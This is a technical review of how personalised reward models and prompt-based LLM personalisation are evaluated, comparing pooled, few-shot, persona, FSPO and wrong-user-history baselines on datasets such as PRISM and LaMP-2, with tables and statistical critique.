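The shared part alone gained 2.9 points over the untuned model without any examples from the new user. Adapting to five examples then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, though this loss is about the size of the variation between runs. If the untuned model were the only baseline, a paper could report that the five examples bring a gain of 1.6 points.

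The shared part seems to have learned common taste. When it was fitted separately on two halves of a larger group of 941 users, the direction from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for that half's own direction. Length doesn't explain this result, since word count predicted only 50.8% of choices.

Eldagla and colleagues found a fault in LoRe's released code while preparing it as a competitor. The code stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a programming-language list, so stray brackets and quotation marks revealed which response had been rejected. Correcting the format lowered LoRe's held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, level with the untuned reward model. The brackets are the same for every user, so a pooled model could exploit them just as well. Leaks of this kind are worth checking for when a personalised model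 far outperforms the untuned model but only ties with a pooled one.

RBD scores each user's held-out pairs with a direction fitted to the whole population (global), one fitted to that user (personal), and one fitted to another user chosen at random (other-user). It measures the gain from personalisation as the difference between personal and other-user accuracy, but that difference can be large even when personal and global accuracy are equal.

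To see why, let user $u$'s true direction be $g+d_u$, where $g$ is common to everyone and $d_u$ is the personal deviation. Fitting on a limited number of pairs adds an error $\varepsilon_u$ to the user's direction, while the whole population supplies enough data to estimate $g$ almost exactly. Write $D$ for the average squared length of the deviations and $N$ for that of the errors, and assume that all of them are independent and average zero. The expected squared distances from the user's true direction are then

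$$\text{global: } D,\qquad \text{personal: } N,\qquad \text{other-user: } 2D+N$$

The other-user distance contains $D$ twice because the direction includes the other user's deviation and lacks the user's own. The personal direction is closer than the other-user direction by $2D$, and closer than the global one by $D-N$. Fitting error cancels out of the first comparison because both directions include it, but it reduces the personal direction's advantage over the global one by the full $N$. If $D=N=1$, the personal and global distances are both 1 and the other-user distance is 3, so the user's own data are much better than another user's but no better than the pooled data.

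Accuracy generally falls as squared distance grows. Hypothetical accuracies that would fit this case are 66% for the personal model, trained on the user's own data, 66% for the global model, and 58% for the other-user model, trained on someone else's data. A paper that compared only the personal and other-user models would report an 8-point gain from personalisation, even though the global model could provide the same gain.

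Among 60 simulated users with strongly conflicting tastes, personal directions scored 91.1%, well above the global direction at 52.2% and other users' directions at about 58%. The real data did not show this pattern, because personal directions were about as accurate as other users' directions on both PRISM and Community Alignment.

### Simulated students for whom pooling fails

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* reports the opposite result with students simulated by a language model. The students arrive one after another, each with 24 questions. For every question, the system shows answers in two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous proof or a worked example, and the student picks one. Scores run from 0 for random pairs of styles to 100 for always showing the student's two best styles.

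The pooled baseline fits one logistic model to all earlier students' choices and does not adapt during a session. CoLSTIM, an existing algorithm, starts from scratch with each student. CODuel, the researchers' own method, uses earlier students' data to estimate what is typical and how much students vary, then adapts to each new student.

| Group of students | Variation common to all students | Variation between students | Pooled | CoLSTIM | CODuel |
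|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out profiles | 7.1% | 50.3% | 17 | 33 | 48 |
| Composite | 13.1% | 30.4% | 31 | 28 | 44 |
| Quirky | 13.0% | 34.5% | 33 | 28 | 46 |
| Earlier profiles, new topics | 20.5% | 28.2% | 39 | 30 | 54 |

(The two percentages are shares of the variation in how well the styles suit the students. Most of the rest is variation from one question to the next.)

On the held-out profiles, the pooled model and another pooled method that ignores the question each score 17, the lowest of all the learning methods. In the other three groups, the pooled model beats CoLSTIM. The held-out profiles are eight descriptions that a language model drafted and the researchers edited, and some almost name a teaching style. A humanities student who learns "by being asked what an idea means" prefers the Socratic tutor on 97% of questions. A lost first-year student who wants to be asked for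 the next line prefers the same tutor on 87%. CoLSTIM does best on these two students, scoring 45 and 44, presumably because a preference that rarely changes is easy to learn from scratch.

Composite students combine seven traits that the researchers drew at random, some with unequal probabilities. For example, 70% want the tutor to give the answer directly when they are stuck, so a pooled model can learn the majority preference. For quirky students, the researchers drew every trait with equal probability and added two quirks, such as disliking numbered lists. The pooled model also beats CoLSTIM on quirky students, so unequal trait probabilities cannot fully explain its advantage.

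The results also depend on which model plays the students. When the researchers used a different one, CoLSTIM beat the pooled model in all four groups, including by 39 to 30 on Composite and 40 to 22 on Quirky. In the same Composite test, showing every student the same pair of styles, which the researchers had chosen on other students, scored 47. The pooled model was therefore a poor population-level baseline in that test, since the fixed pair beat it by 17 points without any learning.

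A purely numerical simulator in the same paper shows the dependence more clearly. It represents each type of user by a vector of length 1, with the same angle between any two types. For $m$ types separated by angle $\theta$, the average vector has squared length $(1+(m-1)\cos\theta)/m$, which measures how much the types' preferences have in common. The last two columns give excess regret, the total by which the displayed answers fell short of the best two available, so lower is better.

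| Types | Angle | Preference in common | Pooled | CoLSTIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60° | 75% | 298 | 911 |
| 4 | 60° | 63% | 454 | 907 |
| 8 | 60° | 56% | 551 | 903 |
| 2 | 90° | 50% | 644 | 905 |
| 4 | 90° | 25% | 1,075 | 905 |
| 8 | 90° | 13% | 1,416 | 905 |

CoLSTIM's regret barely changes, since it learns each user separately. The pooled model's regret rises steadily as the common part shrinks, and passes CoLSTIM's when that part is somewhere between 50% and 25%. With four types, widening the angle from 60° to 90° reverses the ranking. So whether pooling beats learning each user separately depends largely on how the simulator is built. CODuel has lower regret than both in all six rows, and it also beats both for all the simulated students under both judges. That result depends less on how the simulator is built, and it suggests that a method should combine the shared part with the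 personal one.

### Reading a win or a loss

If a personalised model beats a pooled model that uses the same embeddings, data and weighting, that is good evidence that information about the user improved the predictions. The baseline should also include anything else in the new method that a pooled model could use, such as giving more weight to badly predicted users. The size of the improvement depends on the population, so a large gain among eight students whose profiles differ by design is little evidence of how much personalisation would help a product whose customers mostly want the same thing.

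A loss or a tie has more possible explanations than a win. Users may agree with one another, be too inconsistent to predict, or have supplied too few pairs, or the method may be bad at using those pairs. In Eldagla and colleagues' comparison, LoRe reached 99.5% on its own training pairs but only 61% on new ones, below the untuned reward model. This result is mostly evidence of overfitting and is poor evidence that the users have similar tastes.

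To check whether PRISM has too few pairs per user, the researchers planted an artificial preference in its embeddings, giving two groups of users opposite tastes along a chosen direction, with 15 pairs per user. With the planted preference, personal directions scored 87.7% and the global direction 57.3%. Without it, they scored 54.2% and 57.3%. Fifteen pairs per user are therefore enough to detect a strong division between two groups, and the method detected none in the real PRISM data. The data could still contain weaker preferences, or ones that the embeddings do not capture. Until a method finds them, the pooled model is the better choice for these users, and it does not require a provider to store anyone's history.

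## Prompting a model with a few of the user's own examples

The easiest way to personalise a pooled model's responses is to put some information about the user in the prompt. This requires no training, and only a few lines of code if the developer already stores users' histories, so a trained adaptation method that cannot beat it is hard to justify.

### Building the prompt

The simplest version draws $k$ items at random from the user's history and puts them in the prompt above the current request, each with the user's label. An item is a past review with the user's score for rating prediction, or a past pair with the user's choice marked for preference prediction. The model then predicts the label for the current request.

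Retrieval few-shot replaces the random draw with a search for the past items most similar to the request. BM25, a common search method, scores each item by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight. Other methods compare embeddings. Random examples show the user's general habits, such as how often they give five stars, while retrieved examples also show how the user treated similar items. Testing both would separate the effect of showing general habits from the effect of showing similar items.

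Another option is a short written summary of the user's tastes, often called a persona. A language model writes it once from part of the user's history, and it then goes in front of every request. Profile-augmented generation (PAG) does this with a fixed, hand-written instruction.

A stated description comes from outside the user's history, such as their age and country or a sentence in which they explained what they want. When researchers simulate users from written descriptions, they can also put the true description in the prompt. This gives a rough upper limit on performance, because real users have no such description.

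### Which examples to show, and how

Zollo and colleagues tested several of these choices with Llama 3 8B and 1,000 simulated users. For each user, they retrieved one, three or five past prompts similar to the new one, and the simulated user's reward function scored the model's reply. Showing the model only the responses the user had liked best worked better than showing disliked responses as well. Including rejected responses by default may therefore weaken a baseline, at least when a small model writes text. The result may not carry over to predicting which of two responses a user prefers, where each example pair has the same form as the question.

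Zollo and colleagues also showed the model each user's least favourite responses, falsely labelled as favourites, and its replies still beat those it wrote without examples. They point out that all the example responses came from models stronger than Llama 3 8B, so even the disliked ones were well written. For generated text, a gain over the same model without examples may therefore have little to do with the user's taste.

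An example's relevance to the new prompt can matter more than whether it came from the user. In another test, each user had only five random past prompts, most of them unrelated to the new one. The researchers searched 10,000 other simulated users for the 20 with the most similar preferences, then used the three examples from their histories that were closest to the new prompt. These worked slightly better than the user's own examples. Similar users are presumably easier to find in this simulation than among real people, because every simulated user's preferences are a mixture of the same ten reward models.

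### Raw examples against written personas

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) compared examples with personas at three model sizes. SynthesizeMe first has a language model guess which response the user chose in past pairs and explain why. It keeps the explanations from correct guesses and tries ten random sets of pairs to find the explanations that best help the model predict a few held-back choices by the same user. The model writes a persona from these explanations. With the persona in the prompt, SynthesizeMe searches in the same way for the most useful examples.

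The table gives the accuracy of untuned Llama models at predicting choices in Chatbot Arena (89 test users) and PRISM (378). The "memory" prompt imitates ChatGPT's memory feature by listing facts extracted from past conversations.

| Information about the user | Arena: 3B / 8B / 70B | PRISM: 3B / 8B / 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 / 53.7 / 56.7% | 51.7 / 52.8 / 54.4% |
| Demographics | – | 55.0 / 54.1 / 53.9% |
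| Memory | 52.3 / 58.1 / 57.6% | 50.9 / 54.2 / 54.2% |
| Selected examples | 53.2 / 55.1 / 62.0% | 51.7 / 54.9 / 57.8% |
| Persona | 50.9 / 57.4 / 53.7% | 51.1 / 53.7 / 53.8% |
| Persona and examples | 52.5 / 57.9 / 62.0% | 51.5 / 53.3 / 57.0% |

(The 95% intervals extend about 4 points either way on Arena and 1.25 on PRISM.)

Examples alone improve the 70B model by 5.3 points on Arena and 3.4 on PRISM, but neither examples nor personas help the 3B model. A persona doesn't help the 70B model either, whether used alone or added to the examples. A researcher who ran this baseline only on the 3B model would conclude that prompting with the user's choices is useless. Demographics, by contrast, help the smallest model on PRISM but not the largest.

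More examples also help the large model, whose accuracy on Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each additional past choice from 2 to 15. But a strong model does not always benefit. In the same paper, the full SynthesizeMe prompt raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on Arena from 60.7% to 63.9% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 68.1% to 66.4%. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google's developers trained the Gemini models on the public Arena data, which would make their accuracy without user information unusually high.

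The wording of a prompt can matter about as much as the kind of information in it. An automatic optimiser rewrote the instruction for composing personas. When the 8B model used an instruction that the optimiser had produced with the 70B model, its accuracy with a persona and examples rose from 57.9% to 61.6% on Arena and from 53.3% to 55.2% on PRISM, using the same user data.

SynthesizeMe chose the "selected examples" for their success on held-back choices, and the model's own explanations accompany them, so this is more than plain few-shot prompting. The comparison has no row for random past choices, so it does not show how much the selection contributed. The scores in the top row are low partly because the benchmark kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly.

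Ryan and colleagues trained a pooled reward model on the two datasets, and it beat every prompt in the table. The 70B version scored 71.5% on Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding SynthesizeMe's prompts to the pooled models, in both training and testing, changed their accuracy by between −2.5 and +1.4 points across all sizes and both datasets, well within the margin of error. The examples had seemed to add five points to an untuned 70B model's accuracy, but they added almost nothing once the model had learned the task. If a developer has a population-level model, few-shot prompting needs to be tested on that too.

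### MUSE and its starting prompt

MUSE, from Byrne, Dylan and colleagues' *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026), is meant to learn from many users how to write good personas for new ones. It starts with a hand-written instruction. In each round, a language model follows the instruction to write personas for some of 40 training users, uses each persona to answer questions about that user, and rewrites the instruction based on its mistakes. After many rounds, the researchers pick the instruction that scores best on 30 other users, freeze it and test it on 200 new users. Each persona contains a summary of at most 600 characters, up to six examples and up to six rules.

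All the systems compared use Qwen3-30B-A3B with frozen weights and differ only in the text before the question. In one task, which the paper calls LaMP-2, the system predicts which of 15 categories a user would give a news article. In the other, LaMP-3, it predicts the score from 1 to 5 that goes with a user's product review. Macro-F1 measures how well a system identifies each category, with rare categories counting as much as common ones.

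| Text before the question | LaMP-2 accuracy | LaMP-2 macro-F1 | LaMP-3 mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 64.5% | 0.388 | 0.500 |
| PAG persona | 74.5% | 0.485 | 0.450 |
| MUSE, learned instruction | 76.5% | 0.501 | 0.425 |
| MUSE, starting instruction | 77.5% | 0.449 | 0.400 |
| MUSE, trained on mismatched users | 74.0% | 0.433 | 0.425 |
| 1 retrieved example | 69.5% | 0.531 | 0.415 |
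| 3 retrieved examples | 76.0% | 0.607 | 0.290 |
| 5 retrieved examples | 76.5% | 0.608 | 0.285 |
| 10 retrieved examples | 78.5% | 0.601 | 0.290 |
| 20 retrieved examples | 79.0% | 0.550 | 0.250 |

If Byrne and colleagues had compared MUSE only with the model given no information about the user, they could have reported a gain of 12 points on LaMP-2 and a 15% lower error on LaMP-3. But the starting-instruction baseline, which runs the same pipeline without the learning, gains 13 points and lowers the error by 20%, so the test detected no benefit from the learning. The learned instruction for LaMP-2 was the starting one rearranged as a structured list, with some general advice added, such as to focus on stable preferences.

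Using the starting prompt as a baseline takes almost no extra work, because a method that optimises a prompt already has one. It also guards against mistaking a high validation score for a real improvement. The instruction chosen on the 30 validation users scored 84.6% on them, eight points higher than on new users, and across nine variants the validation score predicted the test score poorly.

On ratings, 20 retrieved examples beat the learned instruction by 0.175 (95% interval 0.095 to 0.260). Byrne and colleagues attribute this to raw ratings preserving exactly how the user uses the scale, which a short persona loses. That is plausible, but they did not test the user's average past rating or random past reviews, either of which would have shown whether similarity to the new review mattered.

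On LaMP-2, the learned instruction does not differ significantly in accuracy from any of the other methods using the user's own history that were tested against it. The methods differ more in macro-F1. A single retrieved example gives lower accuracy than any of the personas but a higher macro-F1, and three to ten examples raise macro-F1 to about 0.6. Retrieval therefore seems to help with the rarer categories, which have little effect on plain accuracy. The paper gives no significance test for the difference in macro-F1.

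### Training on mismatched users

As a further control, Byrne and colleagues repeated the learning with shuffled histories, so the model wrote each training user's persona from another user's history but answered questions about the original user. They then tested the resulting instruction on the 200 new users with correct histories, whereas a wrong-user control supplies the wrong history at test time. If the learning had captured how to match a person to a history, shuffling should have destroyed it. The instruction learned from shuffled histories scored 74.0% on LaMP-2, not significantly different from the 76.5% for the one learned from correct histories, and the two tied on LaMP-3.

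Byrne and colleagues conclude that the training objective could not distinguish a user's own history from a stranger's, which they call "meta-objective collapse". The evidence for that explanation is thin. When they measured the objective again on the 30 validation users, accuracy was 83.3% with the users' own histories and 80.0% with strangers' histories. With two questions per user, that is 50 correct answers out of 60 against 48. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.0 to +11.7 percentage points, so the data don't rule out a substantial effect.

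Their own test results suggest that the effect exists. When the persona was written from another randomly chosen user's history, accuracy on the 200 test users was 66.5%, eight points below PAG. The validation set was probably too small to detect a difference of this size. The finding that MUSE did not improve on its starting instruction holds either way.

### What one test item per user can rule out

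Each of the 200 users supplies one test question per task, so LaMP-2 compares the two instructions on 200 questions. The learned and starting instructions were both right or both wrong for 172 users. Only the learned instruction was right for 13 users, and only the starting one for 15. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired answers, uses only these 28 users. For the difference to be significant at the 5% level, one instruction would have had to be the only right one for at least 20 of them, a lead of 12 users or 6 percentage points.

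The lack of a significant difference does not show that the two instructions perform equally well. The 95% interval runs from a lead of 4.5 points for the learned instruction to a lead of 6.5 for the starting one. A large benefit from learning is therefore unlikely, but a benefit of 3 points is still possible, which is more than most personalised methods gain over a pooled model on PRISM or TL;DR. On LaMP-3, the learned instruction could still have an error 0.045 lower than the starting one.

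Testing one item per user is a sensible way to estimate an average. Asking 200 users one question each usually gives a more precise average than asking 20 users ten each, because one person's answers resemble each other. But a single answer cannot show whether a method reliably helps a particular user. If the learned instruction raised scores by 20 points for half the users and lowered them by 20 for the other half, the average would not change, and nobody could tell from these data which users it had helped.

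*Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results. Its persona method also ties with retrieval on news categories and loses on ratings. However, its figures for the baselines it shares with MUSE are identical to MUSE's to the third decimal, although it describes the model as "7B-class", which Qwen3-30B-A3B is not. The two papers presumably report the same runs, in which case at least one of them describes the model wrongly. They should count as one piece of evidence, somewhat less secure than either paper suggests.

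### FSPO, or training a model to read examples

Few-shot preference optimisation, which Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *FSPO*, trains the language model itself to make use of the examples. At each step, the researchers sample a simulated user, put several of that user's choices in the prompt and train the model on another choice by the same user. Their main version uses IPO, a close relative of DPO, with the loss

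$$\mathcal{L}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x,E)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x,E)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x,E)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x,E)}$$

where $E$ stands for the examples, $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_0$ for the model before this stage. The quantity $h$ grows as training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the loss is lowest when $h$ reaches $1/(2\beta)$. A new user then needs only a prompt with a few choices. In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user and then answers with that description in view.

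The largest test, Roleplay, has 1,500 simulated users and general questions such as what to do at the weekend. All the systems build on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Given the simulated user's description, GPT-4o compares each system's reply with one from the untuned model.

| System | Sees the user's choices? | Win rate over the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | No | 50.0% |
| Rewards-in-Context, which conditions on reward scores | Not as examples | 53.3% |
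| Few-shot supervised tuning, after GPO | Yes | 62.8% |
| Few-shot prompting | Yes | 63.2% |
| VPL | Yes | 67.3% |
| IPO on pooled preferences | No | 72.4% |
| FSPO with DPO | Yes | 81.3% |
| FSPO with IPO | Yes | 82.6% |
| FSPO with IPO and a written description | Yes | 90.3% |
| Untuned model with the true description | No, sees the description | 90.9% |

Few-shot prompting is the right baseline for isolating the effect of training because it uses the same model and the same examples. FSPO leads it by 19.4 points, compared with 32.6 points over the untuned baseline. The paper reports no direct comparisons between FSPO and its rivals on simulated users, so these leads are differences in win rate against a common opponent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the win rates would imply that FSPO beats few-shot prompting about 73% of the time and pooled IPO about 64%.

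However, training can teach the model both what these simulated users like in general and how to use the examples. Four of the systems make it possible to examine these two effects separately.

| | No examples | The user's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 50.0% | 63.2% |
| Trained with IPO | 72.4% | 82.6% |

If training had made the model better at reading examples, the examples should help the trained model more than the untuned one. They raise the untuned model's win rate by 13.2 points and the trained model's by 10.2. Win rates are hard to raise near the top of the scale, so it is fairer to add the effects as log-odds, which are differences in strength in the Bradley-Terry model. Few-shot prompting adds $\log(0.632/0.368)=0.54$ and pooled training adds $\log(0.724/0.276)=0.96$. If the effects of general training and ordinary few-shot prompting simply added up, the total would be 1.50,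 which corresponds to a win rate of 81.8%, very close to FSPO's 82.6%.

FSPO may still have learned something about using examples. A model trained without examples might use them badly when prompted with them, in which case the simple sum would overestimate its performance. The paper does not include the baseline that would settle this, which is the pooled IPO model prompted with the same eight choices.

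FSPO's win rate also depends on the number of examples. It is 65.7%, 69.3% and 72.1% with one, two and four choices in the prompt, and it exceeds the pooled model's 72.4% only with eight.

FSPO also beats few-shot prompting in the other simulated tests, by widely varying amounts. In ELIX, the model writes explanations suited to a reader's education, and in Reviews, it writes film and book reviews in a user's style.

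| Test | Few-shot prompting | Few-shot supervised tuning | FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIX, five education levels | 92.4% | 91.2% | 97.8% |
| ELIX, 550 mixed backgrounds | 81.4% | 82.9% | 91.8% |
| Reviews, 4 examples, known kinds of user | 66.6% | 66.5% | 78.4% |
| Reviews, 4 examples, kinds absent from training | 61.9% | 66.1% | 71.3% |
| Reviews, 8 examples, known kinds of user | 69.1% | 65.6% | 80.4% |
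| Reviews, 8 examples, kinds absent from training | 59.1% | 70.7% | 73.6% |

On the easier ELIX test, prompting without training wins 92.4% of comparisons, so it achieves almost all of FSPO's apparent advantage over the untuned model. The extra examples in Reviews help the prompted model with known kinds of user but not with new ones. A researcher who tries several values of $k$ for a new method should do the same for the prompt.

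FSPO's Roleplay win rate rises to 90.3% when the model writes a description of the user before answering, but few-shot prompting is tested without this extra step. Asking the untuned model to describe the user from the same eight choices before replying would have been a closer comparison.

### FSPO with real people

Singh and colleagues also recruited 50 people through the online platform Prolific. Each participant first chose between pairs of responses to nine questions, then compared replies from FSPO and a baseline to 11 new questions. FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the untuned model and 72.3% of those with a model given supervised training on varied responses from the same dataset. The researchers matched the replies on length, paragraph format and number of viewpoints, which removes some common reasons for preferring one system.

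Neither baseline saw the participants' choices, so the study does not test whether FSPO beats few-shot prompting with real people. It also does not show how much of FSPO's win came from personalisation, since the pooled IPO model beat the same untuned model even more often, though GPT-4o judged that comparison.

In a second result based on real preferences, reported in the paper's appendix, FSPO predicts held-out choices on PRISM with 82.8% accuracy, against 61.7% for pooled IPO. This is remarkably high, since no method in Cai and colleagues' comparison exceeded 65.3% on their version of PRISM. Singh and colleagues do not explain how they divided each user's pairs between the prompt and the test. PRISM users judge several responses at once, so if one pair from a turn was in the prompt and another was in the test, the prompt could reveal the favourite response in the test pair. Whether this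 happened is unknown, but few-shot prompting with the same pairs would have been a quick check, because even a model without FSPO training could exploit such an overlap to some extent.

### Matching the number of examples

A method that reads $k$ examples has more information than a prompt with fewer. Suppose a new method reads 20 of a user's past reviews and predicts ratings with an error of 0.27. It would beat the prompt with five retrieved examples in the MUSE table (0.285) and lose to the one with 20 (0.250). In the first comparison, the benefit of 15 extra reviews would be mistaken for a benefit of the method.

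Matching $k$ is harder when one system reads examples and the other searches them. MUSE writes each persona from at most 24 past items. Retrieval puts up to 20 in the prompt but picks them from the whole history, which had a median of 188 items according to Yoon and colleagues. More items might not have helped MUSE, since varying its limit from 4 to 32 moved LaMP-2 accuracy only between 74.5% and 77.0%, with no trend. A careful comparison gives both systems the same stored history and reports separately how much text each puts in the prompt.

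The baselines must also use the same model as the method being tested. *Using Context Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on personalised reward models, runs all its methods on models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, including baselines that read the user's past choices or a written summary of them. Using the same models isolates the effect of the method, but models this small may handicap the baselines, since Ryan and colleagues' 3B model gained nothing from examples. Retrieval prompting with LLaMA-2-7B, an older model, can also perform near chance. As with untuned baselines, a developer who could use a larger model also needs to see that model's results, with the same examples in its prompt.

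### When the prompt costs too much

Yoon and colleagues estimate that each retrieved LaMP example takes about 100 tokens, or word fragments, and a whole persona takes 250. Twenty examples therefore add 2,000 tokens to every request. Writing a persona from 24 items requires reading roughly 2,400 tokens once, then adding 250 to each request, so it uses fewer tokens in total than twenty examples from the second request onwards. Compared with three retrieved examples, which take 300 tokens per request, it would take about 48 requests for the persona's total to be as low. On LaMP-3, those three examples also have a lower error than MUSE's best persona (0.290 against 0.400), so saving tokens is a poor reason to prefer a persona for that task.

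Preference pairs are much longer. FSPO's responses to Roleplay questions average about 250 words, so eight pairs add about 4,000 words to the prompt. A provider can process a fixed set of examples once and reuse the result, but retrieved examples change with every request, and the search adds some delay. Prompts with raw examples also expose the user's past text each time, which may rule them out where privacy matters. Some models now accept a million tokens, so very long histories are less of an obstacle than they were, but a provider still has to pay to process them.

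None of these drawbacks makes the baseline unfair as a measure of accuracy. If a trained method matches the accuracy of a prompt with 20 retrieved examples while using a tenth of the text, it is more efficient, but readers can only see this if the paper also reports the longer prompt's accuracy. The comparison becomes unfair when the prompted model has to drop examples to fit its context window while the trained method uses them all, or when researchers tune the new method over dozens of settings but write the baseline's prompt only once.

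## Removing a user's history or replacing it with someone else's

Beating few-shot prompting, even in a fair comparison, doesn't show that a method uses the user's history. Researchers can test this by keeping the method the same and either removing the history or replacing it with another person's. The replacement test, called a wrong-user control, measures how far accuracy falls, and its result depends heavily on whose history they choose.

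| Control | What the model reads about the user | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden history | Nothing, although it trained with histories | Does this trained model depend on having a history? |
| Trained no-history model | Nothing, in training or in testing | Do histories make better predictions possible? |
| Random user's history | The history of someone picked at random | Does it matter which history the model reads, for whatever reason? |
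| Similar user's history | The history of someone with similar content | Is the user's own history better than a similar one? |
| Synthetic history | Items from several other people, chosen to match the user's topics | Does anything matter apart from the topics? |

The first two controls look alike, since the model sees only the request in both. But a model that had a history for every training example never learned to manage without one, and hiding the history can hurt it for that reason alone. Writing $A_{\text{none}}$ for the accuracy of the trained no-history model,

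$$A_{\text{own}}-A_{\text{hidden}}=(A_{\text{own}}-A_{\text{none}})+(A_{\text{none}}-A_{\text{hidden}})$$

The first bracket is the benefit of having histories at all, and the second is the drop in performance from removing an input that the model has come to rely on. A hidden-history control measures their sum. For a language model that reads examples in its prompt and has not been trained on histories, the two controls are the same.

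### Five controls on one task

In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) ran all five controls on the news-category version of LaMP-2, which Byrne and colleagues also used. They left the language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, unchanged and trained an adapter for it. The adapter compresses six of the user's past articles into eight vectors, which the language model takes as input along with the new article.

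The random-user control shuffles the histories so that nobody keeps their own. The similar-user control reassigns them to maximise total embedding similarity. Each synthetic history consists of six articles by other users, chosen so that the articles' average embedding is close to that of the user's own six. In a stricter version, each article also has the same category as the one it replaces.

| History | Accuracy | Difference from the trained no-history model |
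|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | +2.3 |
| Synthetic, matched on text and category | 78.4% | +1.3 |
| Synthetic, matched on text | 78.2% | +1.1 |
| None, in a model trained without history | 77.1% | – |
| The user's own category names, without the articles | 76.7% | −0.4 |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | −1.3 |
| None, hidden at test time | 74.5% | −2.6 |
| A random user's | 69.2% | −7.9 |
| A random user's category names, without the articles | 68.0% | −9.1 |

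(The figures are averages over three training runs and 1,605 articles from 323 users. The differences come from unrounded accuracies. Always predicting the commonest category scores 47.6%.)

The user's own history adds 4.8 points compared with the same model with its history hidden, and 2.3 points compared with a model trained without history. The smaller figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to collect histories, because a provider who collected none would train the model without them. The other 2.6 points arise because a model trained with histories does worse when they are hidden than a model trained without them. The smaller gain appears in all three runs (2.1, 2.1 and 2.6 points), although Romanova and colleagues warn about small differences between separately trained models. Repeating one run of a simpler version with the same random seed changed its accuracy by a whole point.

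A trained no-history model requires one more training run. Giving histories to a model trained without them is not a usable shortcut. When the researchers tried it, the model ran category names together and produced no valid answers.

### What a stranger's history changes

Replacing the user's history with a random user's lowers performance by 10.1 points. Of that drop, 2.3 points are the benefit of the user's own history over no history, and the other 7.9 are harm from the stranger's history. The history always belonged to the right person during training, so the model learned to rely on it and does so at test time even when it is a stranger's. A large drop therefore shows that the model uses the history, but is weak evidence of how much the history helps.

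A random swap also changes the subject matter. A user who writes about politics may receive the history of someone who writes about food. To measure how much the topics matter, Romanova and colleagues replaced the articles in each history with the names of their six categories. The model scored 76.7% with the user's own category names and 68.0% with a random user's. That 8.7-point gap is 86% of the 10.1-point gap between full histories, even though the model had never trained on bare category names. The category names therefore reproduce most of the effect without the style or opinions in the articles.

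The model leans towards the categories in whatever history it reads, but the effect isn't simple copying. Predicting the most common of the six categories scores only 43.6%, below the rule that predicts the same category for everyone. Compared with a similar user's history, the user's own history raised accuracy by 9.6 points on articles whose correct category appeared only in the user's own history and by 3.0 points when it appeared in both. It lowered accuracy by 4.6 points when the category appeared only in the similar user's history. On the other 572 articles, whose category appeared in neither, the overall averages imply that the user's own history still raised accuracy by about 4.4 points, so shared categories don't fully explain the effect.

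The synthetic histories reduce the topic mismatch further. When the replacement articles match the originals in text and category, the user's own history leads by only 0.9 points. The 95% interval from resampling runs and users is 0.1 to 1.8, but an interval based only on the three runs includes zero. Whether the replacement comes from one real person also seems to matter little. Real histories from similar users scored 75.8%, and so did a synthetic history that combined articles from many people and was built to be just as similar to the original.

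But matching on category may remove too much. The category is what the system has to predict, so a person's usual categories are arguably the preference under study. The remaining 0.9 points measure only what the user's own articles add once the model knows the user's topics and categories, not the value of the whole history.

Replacing only a small part of a user's history can lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the model ignores it. Replacing one or two of the six articles changed accuracy by at most 0.5 points, whoever the new articles came from. When they came from a random user, accuracy fell by 1.7 points after three replacements, 4.5 after four and 10.1 after all six.

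### Seen and unseen users

All 323 test users also appear in the LaMP-2 training file, with different articles. A model could therefore learn during training which categories each user's articles tend to have, and at test time use the history only to recognise the user. These tendencies are strong enough that predicting each user's most common training answer scores 67.5%.

Romanova and colleagues therefore split the users into two halves, trained on one half at a time and tested on both. The table shows how much the user's own history outperformed each control, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

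| Control | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| History hidden at test time | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Random user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Synthetic, matched on text | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Synthetic, matched on text and category | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

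For unseen users, swapping in a random user's history still lowers performance by 7.9 points, with an interval well clear of zero. Using their own history improves performance by only 0.8 points over hiding it and 0.65 points over using a similar user's, and both intervals include zero. Running only the random swap would therefore make personalisation for new users look strong when the other two comparisons show little evidence of it.

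The true benefit could be smaller than 0.8 points. The researchers did not train a model without histories on either half, so the estimate comes from hiding the history from a model trained with histories. In the main experiment, that comparison overstated the benefit by 2.6 points. If the overstatement were similarly large here, unseen users would be better off with a model that had never trained on histories. This is an extrapolation, and training the missing baseline would settle it. However, the models trained on each half also saw fewer users, which may have made them worse at generalising to new ones, and the intervals still allow a benefit of about two points.

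In another experiment, the researchers replaced each user's history with that of one similar stranger and kept the same pairing throughout training and testing. This model scored 78.9%, almost as high as the 79.4% of the model that used the correct histories, and it fell to 76.1% when users got their own histories back. The model could have learned to recognise each user from the stranger's history, because the pairing never changed, or it could have learned from the stranger's similar topics. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but in either case, high accuracy on users seen in training doesn't require the history to be the user's own.

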